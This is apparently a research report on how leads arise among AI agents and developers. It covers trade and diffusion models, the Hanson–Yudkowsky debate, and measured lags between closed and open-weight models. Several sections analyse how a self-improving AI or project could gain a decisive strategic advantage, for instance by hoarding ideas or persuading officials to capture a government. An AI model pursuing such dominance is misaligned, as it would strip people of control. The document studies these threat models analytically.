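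A leader with many customers also benefits from being able to sell the same insight repeatedly. With ten followers instead of one, each holding 50 units, the leader starts with 100 out of 600, or 16.7 per cent. If it sells the insight to all ten, and each sale creates 30 units that the two sides split equally, each follower gains 15 and the leader gains 150. The leader now has 250 out of 900, or 27.8 per cent, without driving a harder bargain than before. This assumes the insight is worth as much to the tenth buyer as to the first. If the buyers compete, some of the value will go to their own customers, and a buyer who resells the insight takes business from the leader.

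### Exchange clubs

With three or more agents, even those that care only about their shares of the total can gain from trading. If a third agent, C, with 50 units joins the original pair, A with 100 and B with 50, then A, B and C hold 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the total. If A and B make the exchange and divide the 30-unit gain in proportion to their wealth, the three hold 120, 60 and 50 units. A's share rises to 52.2 per cent and B's to 26.1, while C's falls to 21.7, although C still has 50 units.

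B and C could just as easily share information with each other and exclude A, the leader. If they create the same 30 and take 15 each, A's share falls from 50 to 43.5 per cent. A leader that refuses to share anything may therefore push the others to share among themselves.

But if any two of the three could create the 30, and only one pair will, no club is stable. Suppose B and C have agreed on 15 each. A can offer B 20 and keep 10, which leaves both A and B better off. C can then offer B 25, or offer A more than 10. Whatever the current agreement, the agent left out can offer one member more and still gain. B can also break up a club with A less openly, by reselling to C what it learned from A.

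A lasting club therefore needs something to hold it together, such as a contract, joint ownership or common goals. In the comments on Hanson's list of factors, Yudkowsky stressed common goals. He thought AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate than Engelbart had been to share the computer mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson's list also includes mutual dependence. Firms that buy parts from each other have less to fear from a competitor's success, because a winner's gains also benefit its suppliers.

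### UberTool and the cost of isolation

Hanson's imaginary firm, UberTool, turns down nearly all these deals. Its plan depends on tools that improve one another in a cycle, as when better drills make better lathes, which make better drills. Hanson wrote that such favourable cycles usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He could see why an investor would be tempted, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion dollars is worth a billion, but he asked what evidence could persuade the investor that UberTool had even that chance.

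Hanson's test case was Engelbart, who had planned such a cycle of computer tools in 1962. According to Hanson, the tools did not make even Engelbart's own team radically more productive, including at improving its tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because he would still have lacked the many small insights. In a post called "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means doing without trade), Hanson objected more generally to visions of self-sufficiency. A firm that isolates itself to protect a few large secrets misses many small improvements made elsewhere.

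How much a firm loses through isolation depends on how fast its own work speeds up. A firm that makes one in every hundred improvements in its field gives up the other 99 if isolation cuts it off completely. A secretive leader, though, may still be able to read what others publish. If the isolated firm's rate of invention then grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's stays constant, it needs 94 years to match the annual output of all the others together, but less than seven if its rate doubles every year.

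Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to be closer to the second case. He used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. An AI that improves its own design changes the mind that will make the next improvement, while a better computer mouse helps an engineer work without changing the engineer's brain. He thought recursivity, together with the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

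Engelbart's failure is good evidence against the idea that a team of humans with better software could become dominant, but weak evidence about a system that can redesign itself. Yudkowsky's distinction explains why an AI might grow faster, but doesn't show that it would grow fast enough to make up for isolation.

### A model in which strong and weak stop trading

The chimpanzees in Yudkowsky's story had nothing that humans wanted to buy. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for AI agents that trade products and services. Their model has a fixed amount of money. Each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on itself and on each of the others, and cares about its average benefit in the very long run.

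Agent A gets a benefit of $a$ from each dollar it spends on its own products and $b$ from each dollar it spends on B's. For B, the benefits are $d$ from its own products and $c$ from A's. If A spends a fraction $p$ of its money on B's products, and B spends a fraction $q$ on A's, A eventually holds $q/(p+q)$ of all the money. Its benefit in each period is then

$$V_A = \frac{q}{p+q}\,\bigl[\,pb + (1-p)a\,\bigr]$$

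Suppose the two agents buy everything from each other, so $p = q = 1$. Each holds half the money, and A's benefit is $b/2$. If A stops buying while B continues, A ends up with all the money and its benefit becomes $a$. A will therefore keep buying only if $b$ is at least $2a$. By the same reasoning, B will keep buying only if $c$ is at least $2d$. If either condition fails, the only equilibrium (a set of choices in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own) is no trade. No trade is an equilibrium even when both conditions hold, because an agent that buys from a partner that never buys back loses all its money.

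The incentive to sell without buying can prevent trade that would help both agents. If each agent finds the other's products one and a half times as good as its own, and they start with equal amounts of money, full trade would raise both agents' benefits by half. But each would do better still if only the other bought, so they would need a binding agreement, as a buyer and seller of secrets do.

Cai and colleagues then consider four agents, two stronger and two weaker. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. In every equilibrium, though, each agent buys only from itself or from the other member of its pair. The strong agents have no reason to buy from the weak ones, so any money the weak agents spent on the strong ones would never come back to them.

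The result depends on the assumption that each dollar buys a fixed benefit. In Ricardo's account of trade, a weaker producer finds customers by lowering its price until it is the cheaper source of something. The agents in this model can't lower their prices. The model also doesn't cover information, which a strong agent can supply to one more customer at almost no cost. It does show that superior products alone don't guarantee trade between strong and weak agents, but it is a poor guide to markets where prices can change.

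### When unequal models bargain

Researchers have begun to measure who gets the better terms when stronger and weaker AI agents trade. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without further supervision. In two of the market's four parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one version, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

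The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The employees were volunteers trading small items with colleagues. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer sales, likewise concluded that people with weaker agents would lose significant money to stronger ones.

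Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations under tighter controls. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a product for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept 64.8 per cent of the joint profit. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini kept only 47.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer.

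A stronger model did not always win against a model from another company. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept just 27.3 per cent of the profit when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. The agents' patience mattered more than their ability or their maker. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each one's profits would shrink with delay. Between the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67 per cent of the profit when delay cost it less than the seller, and about 26 per cent when delay cost it more. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Anthropic's market, but that instruction changed only how they bargained, not what they stood to lose by waiting.

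The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, this happened in 19.2 per cent of cases for the lowest tier and never for the flagships. Even capable models may be accepting worse terms than they could get. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language models often work out early and accurately what the other side wants, but don't consistently use that knowledge to get better terms. The advantage of a stronger model could grow if developers train models to use it.

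All these agents traded ordinary goods, so applying the results to information is partly guesswork. Averaged over the two roles, GPT-5.2 took about 59 per cent of the gains from trade with GPT-5-mini. A leader that always got those terms from a single follower would move towards 59 per cent of their combined wealth. If it began with two-thirds, as in the earlier example, trade would slowly reduce its share. With ten followers that traded only with the leader, it would move towards 59 per cent of the wealth of all eleven, because it would gain from every trade while each follower would gain only from its own.

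## How the spread of innovations limits or widens a lead

Besides buying information from a leader, followers hire its staff, study its products and copy what it publishes. Whether this keeps the leader's advantage small depends on how much the leader discovers in the meantime.

### Hanson's list of factors

In November 2008, Hanson asked how far the best firm in an industry is likely to be ahead of the others. His post *Friendliness Factors*, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, lists fifteen influences on how much competitors' results vary.

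Some factors bring competitors' results closer together. Leaks let competitors copy the best product, and shared standards make leaked information easier to understand and use. Agreements to share information also spread it. Other factors drive results apart. One is cumulative advantage, where a firm that wins one round gains resources that help it win the next. A firm can also get ahead by being the first to seize something valuable, if taking and defending it costs much less than it is worth. Legal barriers may prevent competitors from sharing information at all.

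Hanson used the term "lumpy design" for products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose every firm has an even chance of getting each choice right. If a single choice is worth 100 points, half the firms score 100 and the other half score zero. If a hundred choices are worth one point each, about 96 per cent of firms score between 40 and 60. As the number of competitors rises, the best firm tends to be less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average.

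Hanson found some reassurance in history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead over everyone else. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, partly because of shared standards.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was difference in design, since competitors built in different ways will vary more and may share fewer standards. He gave most weight to cumulative advantage and to recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself. The two men largely agreed about which factors matter but disagreed about how strong each would be, which can't be settled by listing them.

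### A leader and a follower

The two-agent model below is this report's own illustration. Let $A$ be the leader's capability and $B$ the follower's. The leader's research makes it grow at a rate $g_1$. The follower's research makes it grow at a rate $g_2$, and it also learns from the leader, which closes a fraction $\varphi$ of the gap per year:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g_1 A, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = g_2 B + \varphi\,(A - B)$$

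Leaks, shared standards and sharing deals raise the diffusion rate $\varphi$, and secrecy and legal barriers lower it. Differences in resources affect $g_1$ and $g_2$.

Dividing each equation by that agent's capability gives its proportional growth rate. The lead ratio $r = A/B$ grows at the difference between the two:

$$\frac{d(\ln r)}{dt} = g_1 - g_2 - \varphi\,(r - 1)$$

The last term increases with the lead, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn. If the leader is twice as capable as the follower, diffusion adds $\varphi$ to the follower's growth rate; if it is ten times as capable, diffusion adds $9\varphi$. The lead therefore stops changing when

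$$r = 1 + \frac{g_1 - g_2}{\varphi}$$

If one agent grows at a rate of 1.0 a year, the other grows at 0.6, and the diffusion rate is 0.2, the lead settles at $1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3$. These rates are continuous, so an agent growing at 1.0 multiplies its capability by about 2.7 each year. The table shows how the lead changes if the two agents start level.

| Years | Lead ratio with diffusion | Lead ratio without diffusion |
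|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 54.6 |

For the first year or two, diffusion makes little difference. By the tenth year, it separates a threefold lead from a fifty-fold one.

The lead settles at the same ratio wherever it starts, so even if the leader begins ten times as capable as the follower, the ratio shrinks towards three. At that ratio, the follower grows as fast as the leader, with 0.6 coming from its own research and 0.4 from what it learns. Even a follower that only copied would settle at a sixth of the leader's capability.

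This supports Hanson's view that leaks can prevent a runaway, but only while they continue. If the leader cuts off all diffusion when it is three times as capable, its lead starts to double every 1.7 years. We also can't determine from the model whether a threefold lead is enough to take control, and if it is, the follower's later progress won't help.

### When growth feeds on itself

So far the growth rates have been constant. Recursivity suggests that they should rise with capability, because a better AI is also a better AI researcher. Economists speak of increasing returns when a larger or more capable agent grows proportionally faster than a smaller one. To include this, replace the research terms with a power of capability, and give both agents the same $g$, so that the leader has no advantage except being ahead:

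$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA^p, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = gB^p + \varphi\,(A - B)$$

If $p = 1$, both agents' research makes them grow at the same rate and diffusion closes the gap. If $p$ is above 1, the leader's growth rate is $gA^{p-1}$, which rises as it improves. Suppose it is ahead by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. Its research then makes it grow faster than the follower by about $g(p-1)A^{p-1}\varepsilon$, while diffusion adds $\varphi\varepsilon$ to the follower's growth rate. The lead widens once

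$$g\,(p-1)\,A^{p-1} > \varphi$$

With $p = 1.5$ and $g = \varphi = 1$, the condition is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A} > 1$, so the lead starts to widen when $A$ passes 4. When the follower is at 1 and the leader is 10 per cent ahead at 1.1, research raises the leader's growth rate by 0.05 more than the follower's, but diffusion adds 0.1 to the follower's, so the lead narrows. When the follower is at 9 and the leader at 9.9, diffusion still adds 0.1 to the follower's growth rate, but the leader's advantage from research is now 0.15, so the lead widens.

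Before the threshold, the lead appears to be disappearing. If the leader's capability starts at 1, it passes 4 after one year, and during that year a lead of 1 per cent shrinks to about 0.74 per cent. The lead is back to 1 per cent after 1.6 years, when the leader's capability is 25, and reaches about 3 per cent after 1.9 years, when it is 400. Someone who measured the lead only in the first year would conclude that it would keep shrinking. The equations give infinite capability after two years, so they must stop holding before then, perhaps because the agents run short of chips or energy.

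Widening a large lead takes more capability than widening a small one. With the same numbers, a fourfold lead widens only after the follower's capability passes 9 and the leader's passes 36. This is because the follower's learning increases in proportion to the gap, however wide the gap gets. Yudkowsky's chimpanzees, by contrast, were too far behind to use human ideas. If a wide gap makes learning harder, $\varphi$ falls as the gap widens, and a large lead becomes easier to extend.

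AIs might also speed up diffusion. A capable follower could make better use of leaked code, learn more from a competitor's published answers, or rediscover a method after hearing that it works. Suppose the diffusion rate rises with capability as $\varphi_0 A^q$. The lead then widens if

$$g\,(p-1)\,A^{p-1-q} > \varphi_0$$

With $p = 1.5$, $g = \varphi_0 = 1$ and $q = 0.25$, the threshold rises from 4 to 16. At $q = 0.5$, $A$ drops out of the condition, so there is no threshold. Because 0.5 is less than $\varphi_0 = 1$, diffusion narrows the lead at every level of capability. If $\varphi_0$ were below 0.5, the lead would widen at every level.

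Increasing returns alone don't produce a runaway leader; AI also has to speed up the leader's research more than it speeds up the follower's learning. Yudkowsky's argument was mostly about the leader's research, and Hanson's was mostly about the follower's learning.

### Time lags and lead ratios

People often describe leads among AI developers in months, and such lags are easier to measure than ratios of capability. A lag of $L$ years means that the follower has reached the level the leader had $L$ years ago. If the leader's capability is multiplied by $G$ every year, then

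$$r = G^L$$

Suppose a follower is always four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26, times as capable. If capability grows a thousandfold a year, the leader is $1000^{1/3}$, or 10, times as capable. The same delay in copying therefore leaves a larger gap in capability when growth is faster.

A lag can even shrink while the ratio grows. In the first model, which has constant growth rates, a threefold lead is a lag of about 13 months. Suppose AI makes both agents' research ten times faster, giving rates of 10 and 6 a year, but leaves the diffusion rate at 0.2. The lead then settles at $1 + 4/0.2 = 21$, and the lag is less than four months. Someone who saw only the lags would think the follower had nearly caught up, although the ratio had risen sevenfold. If diffusion also became ten times faster, the ratio would stay at 3 and the lag would fall to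 40 days.

Even if everyone has an invention after a certain time, as Takahashi assumes, that fixed delay can leave followers far behind when growth is rapid.

### A leader that learns from everyone and shares nothing

In the two-agent model, knowledge passes only from the leader to the follower, but a real leader would also learn from others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could use what it learned from others to get far ahead, even if many projects were advancing together.

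Kokotajlo was answering people who think a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage only by out-inventing the rest of the world. They expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing technology. For the sake of argument, he accepted a slogan he attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo still put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

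Kokotajlo first considered how large a lead would be enough. He judged that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. He imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years. He said he was no historian but was fairly confident in the comparison.

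He then described how a project could get such a lead. Each project can publish an innovation or keep it private, and can use its own private innovations as well as all public ones. Suppose the world publishes 900 innovations a year, the leader keeps another 100 to itself, and its closest rival keeps 80. After a year, the leader can use 1,000 innovations and the rival 980, a gap of 20. After two years, the gap is 40, although the leader has invented far less than the others combined. If having more innovations also speeds up research, the gap grows faster.

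Kokotajlo thought leaks would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with AI research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. Spies inside the Manhattan Project passed information to the Soviet Union, which still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo argued that it is much harder to stop leaks from a whole economy than from one project.

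In the scenario Kokotajlo thought plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" but keep learning from public research. One company is a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach his 30-year benchmark only if the speed-up were at least 60 times.

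### The cost of hoarding

Critics objected that a project that hoarded its technology would run out of money. A company that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research, and in a fast-growing economy that revenue would soon exceed what the hoarder's backers could afford. Kokotajlo had argued that investors, parent companies or governments could fund a project for about five years, noting that DeepMind cost its parent company about a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit. But a billion dollars is a small part of today's economy. If AI were driving most economic growth, the leading project might need a large share of the world's investment, which is harder to get without selling anything, though a government could raise the money by taxing everyone else.

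A company could also sell the use of its AI and keep the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. This would meet much of the objection about money, but competitors could train their own models on the answers it sells (distillation).

Another objection was that the other projects could form a coalition and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, so sharing it across a coalition is harder than ordinary trade. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project could still end up dominant. This second reply weakens the original claim, because a coalition that includes most of the world economy is a very different ruler from a single company.

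### Kokotajlo's correction

By January 2021, Kokotajlo had realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he thought his critics had missed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay a year ahead.

He compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same holds for projects if each one hoards all its ideas and discovers new ones in proportion to those it can use. If the leader instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds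 shrinks dramatically.

A calculation shows how dramatically. Suppose the leader's stock of ideas, $A$, grows at a rate $g$. Its own research supplies a fraction $s$ of this growth, and public ideas, which reach both projects, supply the rest. The follower's research is equally productive for the ideas it has. The public ideas cancel out when we subtract one project's growth from the other's, so the gap in ideas, $D$, grows only at $sg$. By the time the leader has ten times as many ideas,

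$$D \text{ has grown by } 10^{s}, \quad \text{while } \frac{D}{A} \text{ has changed by a factor of } 10^{\,s-1}$$

At $s = 0.1$, the gap in ideas has grown by 26 per cent, but relative to the leader's whole stock it has shrunk to about an eighth of its original size. A small lead in time shrinks by the same factor, so a one-year lead becomes about six and a half weeks. The lead shrinks because both projects have equal access to most new ideas, even though nothing has leaked from the leader.

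Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, because this force makes a decisive advantage less likely the more widely research is distributed. He still thought that a corporation starting with about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably gain a decisive advantage. The calculation doesn't clearly support that figure, because at $s = 0.3$ the gap in ideas doubles but the relative lead falls to a fifth.

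The effect of sharing ideas depends on what kind of lead wins a conflict. A commenter suggested that it might be the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If one private invention disables an opponent's weapons, the number of other ideas the two sides share makes little difference. If strength comes from overall productivity, the ratio between the two sides matters more, and public research protects the follower. Kokotajlo thought it would help to know whether the lead needed to dominate had become shorter in the past as ideas came faster.

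He also reported that Christiano agreed a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but did not expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of larger ones. A company might take over a government through lobbying and activism, with help from its AI, without fighting it. It would then need a lead in persuasion over the government's officials, which could be much smaller than the lead needed to defeat an army.

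### Leaders and followers in economics

Economists have studied similar contests between firms for decades. In their models, unlike in the two-agent model above, firms choose how hard to work, and their choices depend on who is ahead.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink when effort and luck both affect their positions. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' joint payoff, which is their combined profits minus the cost of their efforts.

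Suppose two firms each earn 3 when they are level, but when one is ahead, the leader earns 10 and the laggard 1. The leader would lose 7 if the laggard caught up, while the laggard would gain only 2. The leader therefore has more reason to work hard, and the gap tends to grow. If the leader instead earned 5 and the laggard nothing, the leader would lose 2 and the laggard would gain 3, so the gap would tend to shrink. The firms' combined profits when level are 6, compared with 11 when one is ahead in the first case and 5 in the second.

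Effort costs can change this result. For example, the firms may be able to relax once the contest is nearly decided. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found cases in which the laggard worked harder although every other effect favoured the leader, so there is no general rule that leaders pull away. If two AIs care only about their shares of the total, their combined payoff before effort costs is always 100 per cent, so profits give neither a stronger reason to try.

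The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates put diffusion at the centre of their model of American business in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2020). Each of the model's many sectors has two main firms, "the best" and "the rest". The further ahead the leader's technology is, the more the leader can charge above its costs. Both firms invest in research, and diffusion sometimes lets the follower catch up quickly. They compete hardest when they are nearly level. If the leader gets far ahead, the follower is discouraged and does less research, potential new firms stay away, and the leader eases off because nobody threatens it.

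Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to the American economy of the early 1980s. To reproduce later trends, they then slowed diffusion, lowered corporate taxes, and raised research subsidies and the costs of starting a firm in the model. The table shows how much of each trend in the model came from slower diffusion.

| Trend since 1980 | Share due to slower diffusion (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Higher market concentration | 96.2 |
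| Higher mark-ups over cost | 84.2 |
| Higher profit share | 78.7 |
| Fewer jobs in young firms | 71.2 |
| Fewer new firms | 50.6 |

They suggest that patents may have caused the slowdown, which would be an example of Hanson's legal barriers. In the 1980s, the 1 per cent of firms with the most patents bought 30 per cent of the patents sold. By 2010, that share had risen to 55 per cent. *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, a 2023 study, used a different kind of model, with many interacting firms. It also reproduced most of the trends, by making a firm's access to better equipment depend on its knowledge gap.

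If the discouraged follower's own growth rate in the two-agent model falls by 0.1 each time $r$ rises by 1, the lead settles at $1 + 0.4/(0.2 - 0.1) = 5$ with the earlier numbers, instead of 3. If the follower gives up altogether, the lead settles at 6, as before. Discouragement therefore widens the gap, but even weak diffusion still limits it. However, an AI leader might not relax as a firm does, especially if it aimed for security or control more than profit.

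These estimates are weaker evidence about diffusion than their precision suggests. Akcigit and Ates inferred that diffusion had slowed because, in their model, slower diffusion fitted the trends best. They did not observe knowledge passing between firms. ITIF, an American technology think tank, disputes the link between diffusion and the decline in business dynamism. Its *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) argues that a wider productivity gap can be beneficial and is not causing innovation to decline. The economist Kevin Bryan notes in lecture slides that the firms gaining market share may be unusually productive and innovative, as James Bessen and others have argued.

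The lead ratio alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In the two-agent model, the lead rises from 3 to 5 if either the diffusion rate halves to 0.1 or the leader's growth rate rises from 1.0 to 1.4. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, productivity in rich countries has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2002 at the leading firms and by less than 1 per cent at the laggards. That widens the ratio by at least a fifth every ten years, and either explanation could account for it. A better test is whether the leaders are growing faster than before. They should be if they have simply become more innovative, whereas Akcigit and Ates would expect them to slow down as the threat from their followers fades.

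## Measured leads among AI developers

The closest thing to evidence about competition among AIs is the record of the companies that build them, but companies are an imperfect proxy for autonomous agents. A company loses secrets when its researchers change jobs and has to sell products that competitors can study, while an autonomous agent might have no staff and sell nothing. An agent might also copy a rival's work much faster than a company could. The figures below measure how quickly companies run by people catch up with one another.

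### How long a model stays on top

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model needs results on at least four to get a score. To measure leads, Epoch AI took each model that outscored every earlier one and counted the days until the next such model came out.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the writer Ramez Naam counted even faster turnover on AI benchmarks, with 14 changes of leader among four companies in twelve months. He concluded that no developer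 keeps a lead for long, and that none has shown it can turn a lead into faster progress.

A single model's lead typically lasts seven weeks, but a developer can stay ahead much longer by replacing its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. By the scores published with the June analysis, an OpenAI model was on top from April 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

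OpenAI's margin was often tiny, though. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, each with an uncertainty range more than 11 points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also recalculates old scores as new results arrive. Its late May scores showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leading for two weeks in early 2026, but its June scores no longer showed that lead.

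### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a rough measure of how long the leaders' abilities stay exclusive.

Epoch AI has estimated this lag for general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate for hacking skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes two later figures, from September and October 2026.

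| Ability | Period or open model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking, British tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Hacking, British tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Hacking, separate index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

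For the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model. It recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This test is generous to open models, and requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the average lag to six months.

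Under the stricter test, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was five months behind closed models on the day of its release. It came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6, a level that closed models had first passed with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by the end of May it was more than six months.

Six months also fits the rest of the data better. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

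AISI compared each open model with closed models that performed about as well, and took the difference between their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, falling short of a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking.

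These results come before the hardest part for followers, which is matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

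The October estimate is higher than the low end of July's, but it uses different tests, so it isn't good evidence that the lag has grown. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to score well on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise the four-month estimate to nearly eight months. Tests could also overstate the gap, because people who test open models through outside hosting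 companies may be testing degraded versions.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower is 8 points behind and gains 10 points a year, while the leader gains 14. The follower would need almost ten months to reach the leader's present level, even though the leader passed the follower's level only seven months ago. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

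### How followers catch up

Followers can copy what leaders publish, hire leaders' staff, build on open weights, or train on answers from leaders' models. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asked whether these methods would let a developer keep up with rivals that have ten times its computing power. He argued that a method closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

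Others can quickly imitate an AI system even when its inventor publishes little. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

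A follower that understands a new method still has to build a model with it. Ho reckons that a company that understood a method on the day of its release might need another three months for the training run, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

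Staff moves may help the leaders more than the followers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but others leave poorer laboratories for richer ones, which can pay more. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. He guesses that this pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

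Open weights give followers a finished network to start from, but leaders can study the same network and take any good ideas in it. The supply of open models also depends on a few companies' decisions. Baidu began releasing open models after DeepSeek did, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed ones. Meta's chief executive argued for openness in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

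Training on a leader's answers (distillation) more plausibly favours followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, so it isn't a neutral source, but the amounts involved would be large enough to matter. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model.

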